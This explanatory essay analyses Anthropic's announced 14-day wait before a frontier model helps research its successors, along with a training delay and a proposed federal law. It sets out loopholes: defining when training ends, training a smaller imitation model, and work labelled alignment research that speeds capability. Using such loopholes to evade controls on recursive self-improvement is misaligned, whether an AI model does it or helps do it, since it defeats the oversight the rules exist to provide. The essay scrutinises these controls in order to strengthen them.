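On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next training run and paused general releases. He said the delay would continue past January if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety. He also said Anthropic would try out a waiting period. According to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, the company will not use each model that "advances the frontier" in research on its successors until 14 days "after training".

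The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. Without it, a new model could start work on its successor the day it was finished.

Nearly every part of this promise could be read more narrowly. The waiting period starts "after training", but developers train a model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns from an enormous collection of data, and in later stages the developer teaches it to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Suppose pre-training ends on 1 March and the later stages end on 29 March. If the wait starts on 1 March, it ends on 15 March, two weeks before the model is ready to use, so it delays nothing. If it starts on 29 March, the company gives up two weeks of research with its best model.

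"Advances the frontier" could mean surpassing the most capable model in the world or surpassing the company's own previous best. Under the first meaning, a new Anthropic model slightly behind a competitor's would need no wait, even if it was far better than anything Anthropic had used for research before. The White House commitments of 2023 had the same ambiguity. The company's own previous best is the more sensible comparison, because the danger comes from a company using a better model than it had last month.

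The wait applies only to the new model. Anthropic might train a smaller model to imitate the new one and use the copy on the first day. That would technically keep the promise, but Anthropic would gain much of what the promise was meant to delay.

Mathur reports an exception for work on security, alignment and safety, once Anthropic has cleared the model for internal use. The exception makes sense because the newest model may be the best at finding weaknesses in the company's defences, and a wait that kept it from such work could leave the company less safe. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

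But the exception depends on the purpose of the research, much as the whaling treaty's did. Mathur also reports that Anthropic is improving its training data and simulated training tasks to make its models better aligned. Better data and tasks can also make a model more capable. If a new model spends its first 14 days improving them, the company can truthfully call this alignment research, and the next model may still arrive sooner. An evaluator could test the work as the International Court of Justice tested Japan's whaling, by setting aside what the researchers said they wanted and asking whether the amount and kind of work made sense for the stated safety aim. The evaluator would need a record of every job the model ran during the 14 days.

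The delay in training covers only pre-training, so Anthropic may keep improving the models it already has. Scripps News notes that the company continued to release new models in recent months, including updates to Mythos and Fable. A pause in *general* release also still allows releases to selected customers.

It is not clear that these measures are commitments. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* says Amodei presents them as experiments rather than permanent undertakings, and Amodei himself calls them first steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time". Because the essay is open about this, Anthropic could end the wait after one model without breaking its word. Outsiders should therefore be careful about relying on the wait until Anthropic writes it into a framework that defines when training ends.

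### Federal law

Amodei wants Congress to make rules like these compulsory. The waiting period he proposes would initially last 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it. It would apply to models with significantly greater capabilities and also exempt safety work. The law would therefore need to settle most of the same questions, but the company would no longer settle them alone.

When he wrote, this was an outline of possible legislation, not a bill close to passing. According to Gallagher, the White House had recommended in March 2026 that Congress override state AI laws without requiring safety frameworks or independent checks at the federal level. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei opposes a broad override and wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. If Congress followed the March recommendations instead, it could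 end California's requirement that developers comply with the frameworks they publish.
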